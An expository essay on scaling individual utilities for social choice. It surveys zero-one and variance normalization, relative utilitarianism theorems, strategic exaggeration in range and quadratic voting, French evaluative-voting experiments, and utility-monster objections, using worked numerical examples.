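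Peitler and Schlag borrow a starker case from a 2021 article by Pearce. A planner chooses between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x because it gives them 1,001 toys each, while y gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If we knew only that four of the five prefer x, x would seem the better choice. To see how little the extra toy matters, we have to compare it with something else, such as one of the healthy children dying, but Arrow's condition forbids that comparison.

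Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened Arrow's conditions just enough to let intensity count and proved that only one rule meets the new set. The main conditions, beyond expected utility, are these:

- Anonymity: if two people swap preferences, society's ranking stays the same.
- Independence of redundant alternatives: an option is redundant if some gamble over the other options is exactly as good for everyone. Society's ranking of the rest must not depend on how people value redundant options.
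- Monotonicity: in a very weak form, if someone's preferences shift towards an option, so should society's.
- Continuity: small changes in people's preferences should not make society's preferences jump.

The second condition replaces Arrow's. In any gamble between X and Z, Ann's and Ben's chances of getting their favourites add up to 1. If both give Y a utility of 0.5, a coin toss between X and Z is just as good for both, so Y is redundant. If both give it 0.6, no gamble between X and Z can match it for both. The new condition therefore lets society take account of whether Y is a good compromise.

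Relative utilitarianism violates the simplest version of continuity. In Börgers and Choo's example, the first person's utilities for three options are 1, 0.5 + ε and 0, and the second person's are 0, 0.5 − 0.5ε and 1. The totals are 1, 1 + 0.5ε and 1. Society prefers the second option however small ε is, but when ε reaches zero, it is indifferent among all three. Dhillon and Mertens needed a more intricate definition of continuity that permits this. They couldn't drop continuity altogether, because a person's weight could then depend on how many other people have the same preferences.

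Peitler and Schlag reach the same rule with simpler axioms. They keep expected utility, the strong Pareto condition and anonymity, but weaken independence so that society can ignore an option outside the current choice only if it is "comparable" to the others. An option is comparable if each person is indifferent between it and some gamble over the others. The gamble can differ between people, so an option is comparable if it doesn't extend anyone's range.

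Their proof relies on options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. Suppose e is best for Ann and worst for Ben, and f is the reverse. On the zero-one scale, society's utility is w_A for e and w_B for f, apart from the constant. If these are the only two options, treating Ann and Ben alike requires society to be indifferent between e and f, so w_A equals w_B. Adding other options doesn't change the weights, as long as they don't extend anyone's range.

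The proof requires at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also meet the axioms. But the proof covers people with identical or exactly opposed preferences, for whom Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't give a formula.

### Which outcomes set the limits

Peitler and Schlag also noticed that Arrow had assumed, without listing it, that removing an option from the menu never changes how society ranks the others. They question this with an example from Sen. Someone might politely leave the last apple in a bowl but take one if there are two, so what else is available can matter. If we keep Arrow's independence condition and weaken this unlisted one instead, we still get a sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1. But 0 and 1 are then assigned to the worst and best options on the current menu, instead of the worst and best of all possible outcomes.

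The kindergarten example shows how much the range of the scale matters. Suppose each child's scale runs from 0 for dying to 1 for surviving with 1,001 toys, and the last toy is worth 0.0001. Curing the fifth child then adds nearly 1 and takes a total of 0.0004 from the other four. If the scale covers only x and y, however, every child gives one option 1 and the other 0, and the extra toys win by 4 to 1. So the example that Peitler and Schlag use against Arrow's condition also counts against their own menu version. Dhillon and Mertens use the wide scale. In a passage quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024), they assume that the options include "each person's best and worst alternative", so the quality of their result depends on the quality of that list.

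On the wide scale, equal limits can also change ordinary policy advice. In another of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist with no production costs charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government is considering a ban on separate prices. With a ban, everyone would pay $30. Economists usually judge such a policy by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they did pay:

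| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total | Students' share of their maximum | Adults' share of their maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 | 25% | 25% |
| Single price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 | 6% | 33% |

The ban produces the larger total surplus in dollars. The last two columns show each group's surplus as a percentage of what it would get if the product were free, its best possible outcome. The ban lowers this percentage by 19 points for each student and raises it by 8 for each adult. Under relative utilitarianism, the ban is therefore worse if the groups are equally large, but better if students are less than about 29% of the buyers. The usual defence of adding up dollars is that the adults could compensate the students and still be better off. Peitler and Schlag prefer to count people because this compensation normally doesn't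 happen.

### Preference strength as a change in probability

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) found a shorter way to fix the weights, starting from a definition of preference strength. Ann's zero-one utility for a gamble p, written Φ(p), is the chance of her best outcome that she considers exactly as good as p. Her preference strength for p over q is Φ(p) − Φ(q), which measures how much she values moving from q to p in chances of her best outcome. If p is as good to her as a 70% chance of her best outcome and q is as good as a 45% chance, the strength is 0.25.

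Karni and Weymark then add one axiom, impartiality, to Harsanyi's. It applies only when one person prefers p to q, another prefers q to p, and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong, society must be indifferent too.

The proof takes a few lines. By Harsanyi's theorem, society's utility is a weighted sum of the Φs. If Ann and Ben have such a dispute and society is indifferent, then

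w_A[Φ_A(p) − Φ_A(q)] = w_B[Φ_B(q) − Φ_B(p)]

The two brackets are equal because the preferences are equally strong, and neither bracket is zero, so w_A = w_B. The same argument applies to every pair of people, so all the weights are equal.

The argument requires a dispute of this kind between every two people. Karni and Weymark get one by assuming that each person has some private matter, a pair of gambles between which everyone else is indifferent. Suppose the colour of Ann's hat matters 0.4 to Ann, the colour of Ben's matters 0.2 to Ben, and neither matters to anyone else. We can halve Ann's stake by replacing her better colour with an even chance of either colour. Let p be a coin toss that gives either Ann her better option or Ben his worse one, and let q be a coin toss that gives either Ann her worse option or Ben his better one. Ann prefers p and Ben prefers q, each with a strength of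 0.1. The method fails if two people have identical preferences, because neither then has a private matter.

Unlike Dhillon and Mertens, Karni and Weymark don't consider what society would prefer if people's preferences were different from what they are. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had written in 1998 that it seemed impossible to derive equal weights without considering this. Karni and Weymark derive them by assuming a way of comparing preference strength instead.

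Börgers and Choo work in the opposite direction and infer the comparison from a planner's choices. Suppose a planner is indifferent between two gambles, and moving from one to the other costs Ann 10 percentage points of her chance of her best outcome and gives Ben 20 points of his. If nobody else is affected, the planner must be giving Ann twice Ben's weight. Three conditions then make this exchange rate one to one:

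- The rate between Ann and Ben depends only on their own preferences. This rules out extra weight for people who differ from everyone else.
- The rate doesn't change when people revalue redundant options. With enough variety in possible preferences, this means that a person's weight can't depend on their preferences at all, which rules out a penalty for bad taste.
- The planner treats everyone symmetrically, so all the weights are equal.

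Börgers and Choo call their approach "positive, not normative". Their theorem describes what a planner who chooses in this way is doing, and they take no position on whether planners should choose this way. They also don't test whether any real planner meets the theorem's conditions.

### Hausman's argument from preference satisfaction

Daniel Hausman reached zero-one scaling in 1995 without any conditions on society. He started from the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be, whether or not they feel satisfied. On this theory, a utility number represents only where the actual state of the world comes in a person's ranking. Comparing Ira's welfare with Jill's therefore means comparing where that state comes in his ranking with where it comes in hers.

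Suppose first that we know only the order of each person's preferences. We can then tell whether someone is at the top of their own ranking, at the bottom or somewhere in between, but no more. Counting the options above and below Ira's position doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide them, and once gambles are included there are infinitely many on both sides. Even if the counting worked, Hausman thinks it would be morally irrelevant, since it would depend on how many things Ira can imagine.

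Arrow had suggested asking whether one would rather be Ira in one situation or Jill in another. Hausman asks whose preference is supposed to settle who is better off. Bystanders' preferences don't determine this, since someone might prefer to be Jill because she is noble, even though she is miserable. Others might prefer to be Ira because they believe he is better off, but then the belief explains the preference, so the preference can't make the belief true. In *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2018) find such preferences less mysterious than critics had supposed, but agree that they aren't a promising way to rescue the theory.

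Suppose we also know the sizes of the gaps between Ira's options and between Jill's. This helps us compare the two people only if their utility scales have limits, because each person is then a definite fraction of the way from the bottom of their scale to the top. We must still show that the two bottoms are equally low and the two tops equally high.

Hausman has two arguments for equal limits. The first is that if Ira and Jill are both at the bottom, neither has any preferences satisfied, and nobody can have fewer than none. Anyone who says that Jill's bottom is lower must be thinking of something besides preference satisfaction, such as pain. The second argument starts with Jill at the bottom of her own ranking. She then acquires exactly Ira's preferences and is at the bottom of that ranking too. Her preferences were wholly unsatisfied before and still are, so her welfare hasn't changed.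 She is now exactly as badly off as Ira would be at the bottom, so she must have been equally badly off before. The same reasoning works at the top.

If this is right, zero-one scaling is the only correct comparison. But Hausman wasn't recommending the rule. The scale covers everything a person has conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off, and people who are good at imagining misery count as better off. Hausman accepts this objection and others, including that people's capacities differ, but he blames the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction. He argues that since zero-one comparisons are ethically unacceptable and we can't do without comparisons, welfare must be something else.

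A supporter of equal limits therefore can't simply adopt the first half of the argument. They could accept the comparisons that Hausman finds unacceptable, or they could say that zero-one utilities measure people's claims on a joint decision and not their welfare. The second response is reasonable, but it brings back the appeal to fairness that Hausman's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

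In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Ruth Weintraub (1996) raises two objections to Hausman's reasoning. The first is that the arguments fail to show that zero-one scaling is the only possible comparison. The second is that the demand that a theory of welfare allow ethically acceptable comparisons can also be used against other plausible theories of welfare. The second objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because a theory that identifies welfare with pleasure also needs a way to compare Ira's pleasure with Jill's.

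Rossi (2011), in *Degrees of Preference and Degrees of Preference Satisfaction*, also questions the assumption that how far an outcome satisfies someone's preferences is the same as how strongly the person prefers it. Rossi treats the strength of a preference as the strength of a desire, which is zero for something the person doesn't care about either way, whereas satisfaction is zero only at the bottom of the person's ranking. So even if Hausman is right about how to compare satisfaction, we may still not know whose desires are stronger.

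### The ethical judgement behind the axioms

The theorems prove that anyone who accepts the axioms has to add up zero-one utilities, but they don't show that equal strengths in Karni and Weymark's sense are morally equal. Suppose we think that going from worst to best matters twice as much for Ben as for Ann. We can still accept that equally strong preferences should cancel out, but we would measure the strength of Ben's preferences as twice his change in probability, and the same proof would then give him twice Ann's weight on the zero-one scale. Anonymity contains a similar judgement, because it makes society's ranking depend only on who prefers what. How much people suffer or enjoy themselves can then affect the ranking only if it shows up in their preferences.

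Karni and Weymark acknowledge that scaling everyone's utility from zero to one is an ethical assumption. They follow the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They find it implausible that an objective measure of well-being, if one existed, would match zero-one utility for everyone. But they add that following such a measure would make people's treatment depend on their capacity for well-being, which some would find unattractive.

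Adding these utilities also involves a judgement about the middle of the scale, a problem Sen raised against Harsanyi and Weymark later made precise. Expected utility theory concerns which gambles people prefer. It doesn't show that the numbers that predict those choices also measure how much people gain. Ann and Ben both put Y at 0.6, so its total is 1.2, compared with 1 each for X and Z. But if their actual welfare were the square of these numbers, Y would be worth 0.36 to each of them, and its total of 0.72 would be lower than the total of 1 for X or Z. Both people would still make the same choices between gambles. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so equal limits don't determine which set of numbers measures welfare.

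Karni and Weymark give three reasons for using the unsquared numbers: a difference in probability is a natural measure of intensity, it makes the calculations simple, and two equally strong claims remain equal when we dilute both gambles in the same way. They call all three reasons contentious. They also say that their theorem isn't a compelling argument for making collective decisions this way, partly because adding an outcome that one person prefers to all the existing ones can change how society ranks the existing outcomes.

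## Equal spread and the problem of exaggerated reports

Zero-one scaling uses only a person's best and worst outcomes, while variance scaling, which gives everyone's utilities the same variance, takes every outcome into account. Under variance scaling, someone whose utilities mostly sit in the middle gets a wider range between best and worst than someone whose utilities mostly sit at the ends.

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively conclude that this is the best way to give people or moral theories an equal say. Roughly, they mean that if someone finds two theories equally probable, both should have equal influence over that person's decisions, and that the method shouldn't favour any theory in advance.

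An exchange rate between moral theories can favour one of them by accident. Average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with only one person, so we might set the rate by matching them there. In a world of billions, nearly every decision that affects population size then has far more at stake on the total view, so that view determines our choice even if we think it improbable. If we match the two theories at worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, the average view nearly always determines our choice.

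One could object that we can't be unfair to a theory, so if a theory implies that little is at stake, perhaps we should represent it that way. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree with one another about whether equal say tells us anything about how theories really compare, but they think it matters for keeping fanatical theories in check. The objection is weaker when we add up people's preferences, because we can be unfair to a person.

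### Bipolar and Outlier preferences

They argue against zero-one scaling mainly by comparing two kinds of theory. A Bipolar theory puts nearly every option at one of two levels, like a view that forbids violating rights and permits everything else. An Outlier theory rates most options about the same, but a few as extremely good and a few as extremely bad. People's preferences can have these shapes too.

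For example, Priya and Omar are choosing one of ten restaurants, each weighted equally in setting the scale. Priya is a vegetarian who can eat at five of them, which she values at 1, and she values the other five at 0. Omar loves one restaurant (1), hates another (0) and finds the other eight equally acceptable (0.5). The standard deviation is 0.5 for Priya's values and about 0.224 for Omar's. Dividing each person's values by their standard deviation equalizes the variance, and it puts Priya's best and worst options 2 units apart and Omar's about 4.47 units apart. Under zero-one scaling the two gaps would be equal, but under equal variance Omar's is about 2.24 times as large as Priya's.

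This can change where they eat. Suppose Omar's favourite serves only meat. Under zero-one scaling it totals 1, while a restaurant that suits Priya and is acceptable to Omar totals 1.5. Under variance scaling, measured from each person's mean, Omar's favourite gets 2.24 from him and −1 from Priya, a total of 1.24. The other restaurant gets 0 from Omar and 1 from Priya, a total of 1, so the group goes to Omar's favourite, where Priya has nothing to eat.

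The defence of variance scaling is that Priya has something at stake more often. The ten restaurants form 45 pairs, and Priya cares about the choice in 25 of them, always by a full point. Omar cares about 17, and in 16 of those by only half a point. If they had to choose between two of these restaurants every week, equal ranges would give Priya more influence over the year, so variance scaling gives her less in each dispute. That makes sense if each person's say is measured over many choices, but it is less convincing if this is the only lunch.

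Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a more dramatic example. Sophie gives 1% probability to an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% to a form of utilitarianism bounded at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at her door, and she can save her family by lying. The scale covers every choice she might face, not just this one.

If the two theories have equal ranges, a single lie spans the absolutist theory's entire range. If a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, saving a family of four is worth only 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. Sophie therefore mustn't lie to save them unless the absolutist theory's probability is below about one in five billion. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject zero-one scaling because they find this incredible.

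Variance scaling shortens the absolutist theory's range compared with the utilitarian one, but whether Sophie may lie depends on the weights. Suppose the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. On that theory, a lie is then 2 standard deviations worse than a permitted option, or 0.02 after we multiply by 1%. Saving four lives outweighs this only if the standard deviation on the utilitarian scale is below about 200 lives. Variance squares distances from the mean, so vast outcomes have a large effect on it. The two extremes alone would raise the standard deviation above 200 lives if their combined weight were more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The example is therefore a good argument against equal ranges, but equal variance gives the answer we want only if catastrophes and utopias have practically no weight.

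### Distance and voting power

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't want to rely on examples alone, so they also give two mathematical arguments.

The first is geometric. With two options, we can plot each theory as a point on a graph, with its value for one option on the horizontal axis and its value for the other on the vertical axis. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal and have no influence on the decision. A theory's influence grows with its distance from the diagonal. We can imagine letting every theory move equally far from it.

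Suppose one theory assigns the two options values of −4 and 1, and another assigns them 3 and 4. The nearest indifferent points are (−1.5, −1.5) and (3.5, 3.5), at distances of about 3.54 and 0.71. To give the theories equal say, we shrink the first or stretch the second until the distances match. The same method works with any finite number of options, with one dimension for each. Straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

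But there are other ways to measure distance. If we add up the differences along each coordinate, the resulting rule equalises the average distance from the median option. If we count only the largest difference, we get zero-one scaling again. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that it isn't obviously the right choice. This argument therefore rules out the version of fixed-sum scaling that Sen discussed, because no natural distance produces it, but it doesn't rule out zero-one scaling.

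The second argument applies the idea of voting power to theories. A voter's power is the chance that their vote decides the election when all the ways the others might vote are equally likely. Similarly, a theory's power is the chance that a small increase in its probability would change the decision, if we knew nothing about how the person's remaining probability was divided. A small increase reverses the order of two options only if they were almost tied, and the chance of a close enough tie is proportional to the gap in value that the theory assigns between them. Two theories therefore have equal power when their average gap between pairs of options is the same.

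This counts every change of decision alike, although a utilitarian cares much more about a decision affecting a million lives than one about a pinprick. We can instead multiply the chance of changing each decision by how much better the new decision is according to the theory. Both the chance and the gain are proportional to the gap in utility between the two options, so we count each pair by the square of its gap. The sum of the squared gaps over all pairs is a multiple of the variance. Priya's squared gaps add up to 25 and Omar's to 5, so multiplying Omar's utilities by √5, or about 2.24, gives Omar and Priya equal power.

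The rules that come out of the two arguments treat Priya and Omar very differently:

| What the rule makes equal | Omar's reach compared with Priya's |
|---|---|
| Range | 1 |
| Variance | 2.24 |
| Average gap between two options | 2.78 |
| Average distance from the median | 5 |

Only variance scaling has support from both arguments, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think the most natural version of each leads to it. The second argument is better because it explains why we should square the gaps. But measuring a theory's gains requires a unit, and the proof uses the same scaled numbers as the rule. Someone who thinks going hungry is worse for Priya than an average lunch is for Omar would reject that unit from the start.

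### Exaggerating within the limits

So far we have assumed that we know everyone's utilities. Often we have to ask, and people may lie to get their way.

Scaling everyone's reports to common limits cancels out any attempt to inflate all of one's numbers, but people can still misreport where options fall between those limits. Suppose Ann's true utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.6 and 0. If she thinks the real contest is between Y and Z, she can report (1, 1, 0), which increases Y's lead over Z in her report from 0.6 to 1. If she thinks it is between X and Y, she can report (1, 0, 0), which increases X's lead over Y from 0.4 to 1.

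Suppose Ann isn't sure which contest matters. Let q be the chance that Y and Z are almost tied for first place and r the chance that X and Y are. Raising Y's score slightly may let Y beat Z, which raises Ann's utility by 0.6, or let Y beat X, which lowers it by 0.4. She should raise Y's score if 0.6q is greater than 0.4r. This comparison doesn't depend on Y's current score, so if raising Y from 0.6 to 0.7 helps, so does raising it to 0.8, and so on up to 1. If 0.6q is less than 0.4r, she should lower Y to 0.

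The same reasoning applies to elections. In range voting, also called evaluative voting, voters score every candidate on a fixed scale, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In approval voting, they only mark each candidate yes or no. If every voter in a range election uses only the top and bottom scores, the election becomes an approval election.

Nuñez and Laslier (2010), in *Overstating*, proved that strategic voters overstate their preferences in this way in large elections with several candidates, so different scales lead to the same possible results. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, gave a general condition for this equivalence. They call a ballot extremal if it isn't equivalent to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other ballots. The ballot (1, 0.5, 0) isn't extremal, because it is an even mixture of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Two rules are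 strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the units. Strategic voters in such elections therefore gain nothing from a scale of 0 to 20 over a choice of yes or no for each candidate.

In small groups, people may have no need to overstate. With only Ann and Ben, Y wins if Ben is honest and Ann gives it more than 0.4. If she gives it less, X and Z tie, and she prefers Y to a coin toss between them.

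A third person can change that. Suppose Cara joins them, with utilities of 0.7, 1 and 0. With honest reports, the totals are 1.7 for X, 2.2 for Y and 1 for Z, so Y wins. But if Ann reports 0 for Y, its total falls to 1.6, and X, her favourite, wins at the others' expense. If Ben expects this, he can report 1 for Y instead of 0.6, which raises its total to 2 and makes it the winner again.

### When equal variance rewards honesty

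Under variance scaling, this kind of exaggeration gains Ann influence over one pair of options but loses her influence over others. Moving Y from 0.6 to 1 or 0 increases the variance of her report, so the rule shrinks all her numbers to compensate.

To see whether lying still benefits Ann, suppose each pair of options is equally likely to be the close contest. The value of a report to Ann is then proportional to the sum, over the three pairs, of her true gap times her reported gap after scaling. For her honest report on the zero-one scale, the sum is 0.4² + 0.6² + 1² = 1.52.

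| Ann's report for X, Y and Z | Value under zero-one scaling | Value under variance scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0 (honest) | 1.52 | 3.70 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.60 | 3.39 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.40 | 2.97 |

Ann does best by raising Y to 1 under zero-one scaling, but by telling the truth under variance scaling. The sum is proportional to the covariance between her report and her true utilities. Because variance scaling fixes the variance of her report, the covariance is highest when the report is a rescaled version of the truth. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for any number of options.

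But this depends on the weights matching Ann's beliefs about which options are in contention. If the polls convince her that only Y and Z can win, she wants the largest gap between those two. Her best report under equal weights is then (0.5, 1, 0), which puts her real favourite, X, below Y. This report produces a scaled gap of 2.45, compared with 2.12 for (1, 1, 0) and 1.46 for a truthful report.

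We could remove this temptation by giving X a weight of zero, because Ann then couldn't stretch the gap between Y and Z. But Ben may think that Z is the option with no chance, and the weights that keep Ann honest would reward him for lying. The rule must use the same weights for everybody, so honesty is everyone's best policy only if they all agree on how likely each outcome is.

In *Comparing Utilities* (2020), AI alignment researcher Abram Demski reports an objection along these lines from Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting theory. Quinn told him that voters are far from sharing beliefs about election outcomes, and that the resulting strategic voting is particularly bad compared with what happens under other ways of normalising. Quinn also argued that how good the outcomes are for voters matters more than whether a voting rule resists lying. Demski didn't fully understand the justification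 but came away thinking that zero-one scaling is probably better in practice, since strategic voters turn it into approval voting, which works quite well.

Ann's report of (0.5, 1, 0) suggests one reason to agree. In range voting, she never benefits from giving her favourite, X, less than the top score, so even a dishonest ballot correctly shows that she prefers nothing to X. With equal variance, the scores she gives to options she thinks can't win have little to do with what she wants. If her polls are wrong, X may lose because of those scores.

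Quinn's complaint, in Demski's account, was about quadratic voting, a close relative of variance scaling. Each voter gets the same budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits, so the squares of a person's votes can't add up to more than the budget. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2020) tested quadratic voting on two samples of California residents, using four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They also tested storable votes, which let people save up votes for the issues they care about most. Both systems let minorities win some of the time. Compared with majority voting, they also raised the researchers' measure of total welfare and reduced inequality in who benefited. These results are encouraging, but each initiative was a choice between yes and no, so there was no middling option like Y for anyone to misreport.

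### Dividing goods when everyone can lie

Joel Sobel's *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (2001) studies what happens when people misreport whole utility functions under relative utilitarianism. In the game it analyses, several people are dividing several goods. Each reports a utility function, which must be increasing and concave, meaning that further units never add more utility than earlier ones. The rule then picks the division with the highest total of zero-one utilities.

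A case with one good shows how someone can gain by lying. Ann and Ben are dividing a cake. Ann's utility for a share x is √x, so she values a quarter of the cake as much as an even chance of getting all of it. Ben's utility equals the size of his share. If both are honest, Ann gets a quarter, because beyond that point any more cake would add more to Ben's utility than to hers.

Ann can do much better by pretending that her utility rises at a constant rate until she has nine tenths of the cake and then stays flat. Up to nine tenths, each bit of cake now seems to add more to her utility than to Ben's, so she gets nine tenths. But Ben can lie too. Suppose each of them claims that half the cake would satisfy them completely. On the zero-one scale, each reported utility then rises at a rate of 2 until that person has half the cake. To take more than half, Ann would have to claim a rate of at least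 2 over a larger share, which would take her utility above the maximum of 1. Neither can gain by changing their report alone, so the reports form a Nash equilibrium in which each gets half the cake, whatever their true utilities are.

Sobel proved a far more general version. It relates the reporting game to a market in which everyone has the same income, prices balance supply and demand, and nobody can demand more of a good than there is. Any division this market could produce with people's true preferences is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the game. Under some further conditions, these are the only divisions produced by equilibria in which people don't randomise their reports. Sobel had already found, in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), that the same market outcomes are equilibria for two people under a class of well-known bargaining rules.

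Equal purchasing power is a respectable way to divide goods, and people still get more of what they prefer because they spend their income on it. But in these equilibria the rule no longer compares the strength of Ann's preferences with Ben's, and that comparison was the reason for adding up their utilities.

### How voters use a bounded scale

Real voters exaggerate much less than the theory predicts, at least when their votes don't count. Much of the evidence comes from France, where researchers have run experimental ballots alongside presidential elections. *Framed Field Experiments* (2010) traces the method to 2002, when 5,000 voters took part in a test of approval voting. *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*, by Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, describes a 2012 experiment in which researchers invited about 5,000 voters in three cities to score the candidates, and 2,340 did.

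The most detailed figures are from the first round in 2017. For *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (2020), Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon invited people who had just cast their official vote at four polling stations to vote again under other rules. More than half agreed, giving 661 usable ballots in Hérouville-Saint-Clair and 1,016 in Strasbourg. Each participant used approval voting and one randomly chosen grading scale, with blanks counted as the lowest grade. In Hérouville the scale ran from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 5.

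| Share of Hérouville ballots | Scale from 0 to 3 | Scale from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only top and bottom grades, all 11 candidates | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| Only top and bottom grades, five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Full extent of the scale used | 83.5% | 65.0% |

If everyone had voted strategically, all these figures would be close to 100%. The middle grades also seem to have carried information. On the shorter scale, 40% of the voters who didn't approve of Emmanuel Macron still gave him a 1 or a 2, while only 7% of those who didn't approve of Marine Le Pen did the same for her.

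The extra detail made little difference to the leading candidates' totals. Jean-Luc Mélenchon came first in Hérouville under approval voting and on both scales, with between 49% and 54% of the maximum score. But little-known candidates gained from longer scales. Jean Lassalle's score rose from 5% of the maximum under approval voting to 12% on the scale from 0 to 5, perhaps because giving a point to someone with no chance of winning seemed harmless.

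These ballots had no effect on who became president, which limits what we can learn from them about honesty. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon expect voters would be more strategic if France adopted such a rule, since parties and the media would explain how to use it. Money also seems to change how people use the scales. *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2016) compared the 2012 voters with laboratory participants whose pay depended on the result. The paid participants used the different scales similarly, while the real voters didn't. Some behaviour in the laboratory still wasn't strictly rational, and the researchers couldn't explain it by a wish to express political opinions.

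The experiments also show that people don't treat the zero of a scale as arbitrary. Grades of −1, 0 and 1 are the grades 0, 1 and 2 with 1 subtracted, so switching between them shouldn't change anyone's ballot. But Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2018) found in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* that the 2012 voters treated negative grades as a special kind of condemnation. In Strasbourg in 2017, the little-known Jacques Cheminade averaged 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 2 and 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, after adding 1 to make the two comparable. Le Pen's averages were nearly the same, at 0.15 and 0.18. Voters who didn't support Cheminade were often reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they knew little about, while Le Pen's opponents readily gave her one.

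About a third of voters using the 0 to 5 scale didn't use its full range, almost always because they never gave a 5. A voter whose grades run from 0 to 3 can widen the gap between two candidates by at most 3 points, while a strategic voter can widen it by 5. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon consider this a serious flaw in longer scales, because people who try to express their views accurately have less influence than people who try to win. Zero-one scaling would fix this by stretching every ballot to the full range. But some voters apparently withheld the 5 because they thought no candidate deserved it, and stretching their ballots would give a mild preference for the least bad candidate the same weight as another voter's passionate support.

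## Unequal stakes: the case against a common limit

Stretching everyone's preferences to the same range can give an inconvenience the same weight as the loss of a home. Suppose a council must choose between two routes for a new road. The northern route requires demolishing Rosa's house, and the southern route adds two minutes to Tom's drive to work. The choice affects nobody else. If the scale covers only these two options, Rosa gives the southern route 1 and the northern route 0, Tom does the reverse, and the two routes tie. If one more commuter shares Tom's drive, the northern route wins by 2 to 1 and the council demolishes the house.

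A scale that covers everything that could happen to Rosa and Tom gives a much better answer. Losing the house might lower Rosa's utility by 0.2 of her range, while the longer drive lowers Tom's by 0.0001 of his. It would then take more than 2,000 commuters like Tom to outweigh the loss of the house. But this number is right only if Rosa's range and Tom's are equally wide. If the distance from Tom's worst outcome to his best were really a tenth of Rosa's, it should take more than 20,000. Critics of equal limits think such differences exist and that ignoring them makes the comparison wrong.

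### Accepting the monster's claim

Some utilitarians accept that a utility monster should get everything. "The utility monster is nothing to be fixed," wrote one commenter on *Destroying the Utility Monster*, who thought the case merely makes people uncomfortable. The commenter argued that we want a theory like utilitarianism because it can give answers where intuition is unreliable, so if we adjust the theory whenever an answer feels wrong, we might as well do without it. Others replied that when reasoning and intuition conflict, the flaw is sometimes in the reasoning. The commenter then weakened the claim, saying that we should at least ask whether the intuition is mistaken.

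Even the weaker claim is a problem for equal limits. In the post's example, each cookie gives the monster 100 units of pleasure and anyone else 1. Ten cookies produce 1,000 units if the monster eats them all, but only 10 if ten neighbours have one each. Rescaling the monster's numbers doesn't change how much pleasure it feels, so a utilitarian who shares out the cookies still gives up 990 units of pleasure. DragonGod, who wrote the post, insisted that all individuals have the same capacity for desire. Another commenter replied that this seemed very unlikely if "capacity for desire" refers to anything real.

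The utilitarian still has to explain how anyone could discover such a difference. The economist Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another, but that we could never detect the difference if it were the same "in all directions" (quoted in Vlaovic 2006, *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*). His point is about what we can know, so it leaves open that the difference exists.

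Vlaovic thinks physical facts could make comparisons of preference strength between people true or false. He starts from the philosopher Tim Schroeder's theory of desire, which draws on neuroscience, and proposes that the relevant facts are about what neuroscientists call learning. He assumes that Schroeder's theory is correct, and he argues only that comparisons are possible in principle, not that anyone can make them yet. Karni and Weymark mention an older proposal by the economist Francis Edgeworth, who used the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as a unit for everyone. By this measure, if Ann can distinguish forty steps between her worst and best outcomes and Ben only ten, Ann's range is four times as wide as Ben's. Neither proposal has won general acceptance, but if either is right, two people's ranges will be equal only by coincidence.

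### Four critics and Hausman's reply

Amartya Sen, the philosophers John Rawls and James Griffin, and the economist Peter Hammond criticised zero-one scaling, and Daniel Hausman replied to all four in his 1995 article. Grilo summarises the four critics' objections as resting on the intuition that two people at the same place in their own rankings may not be equally well off.

Rawls observed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that the scaling and the equal-totals alternative Sen had raised both assume, in effect, that everyone has a similar capacity for satisfaction. He thought this a strange assumption to make just to get a standard of comparison.

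An example from Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) shows what the assumption leaves out. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is exceptionally good at enjoying life. He was arguing against total utilitarianism, which gives more money to the person who gets more utility from it. Suppose the disabled person's utility is √x for an income of x, the other person's is 2√x, and they have 100 to divide. Maximising the total gives the disabled person 20 and the other person 80. Under zero-one scaling, both functions become √x/10, so each person gets 50.

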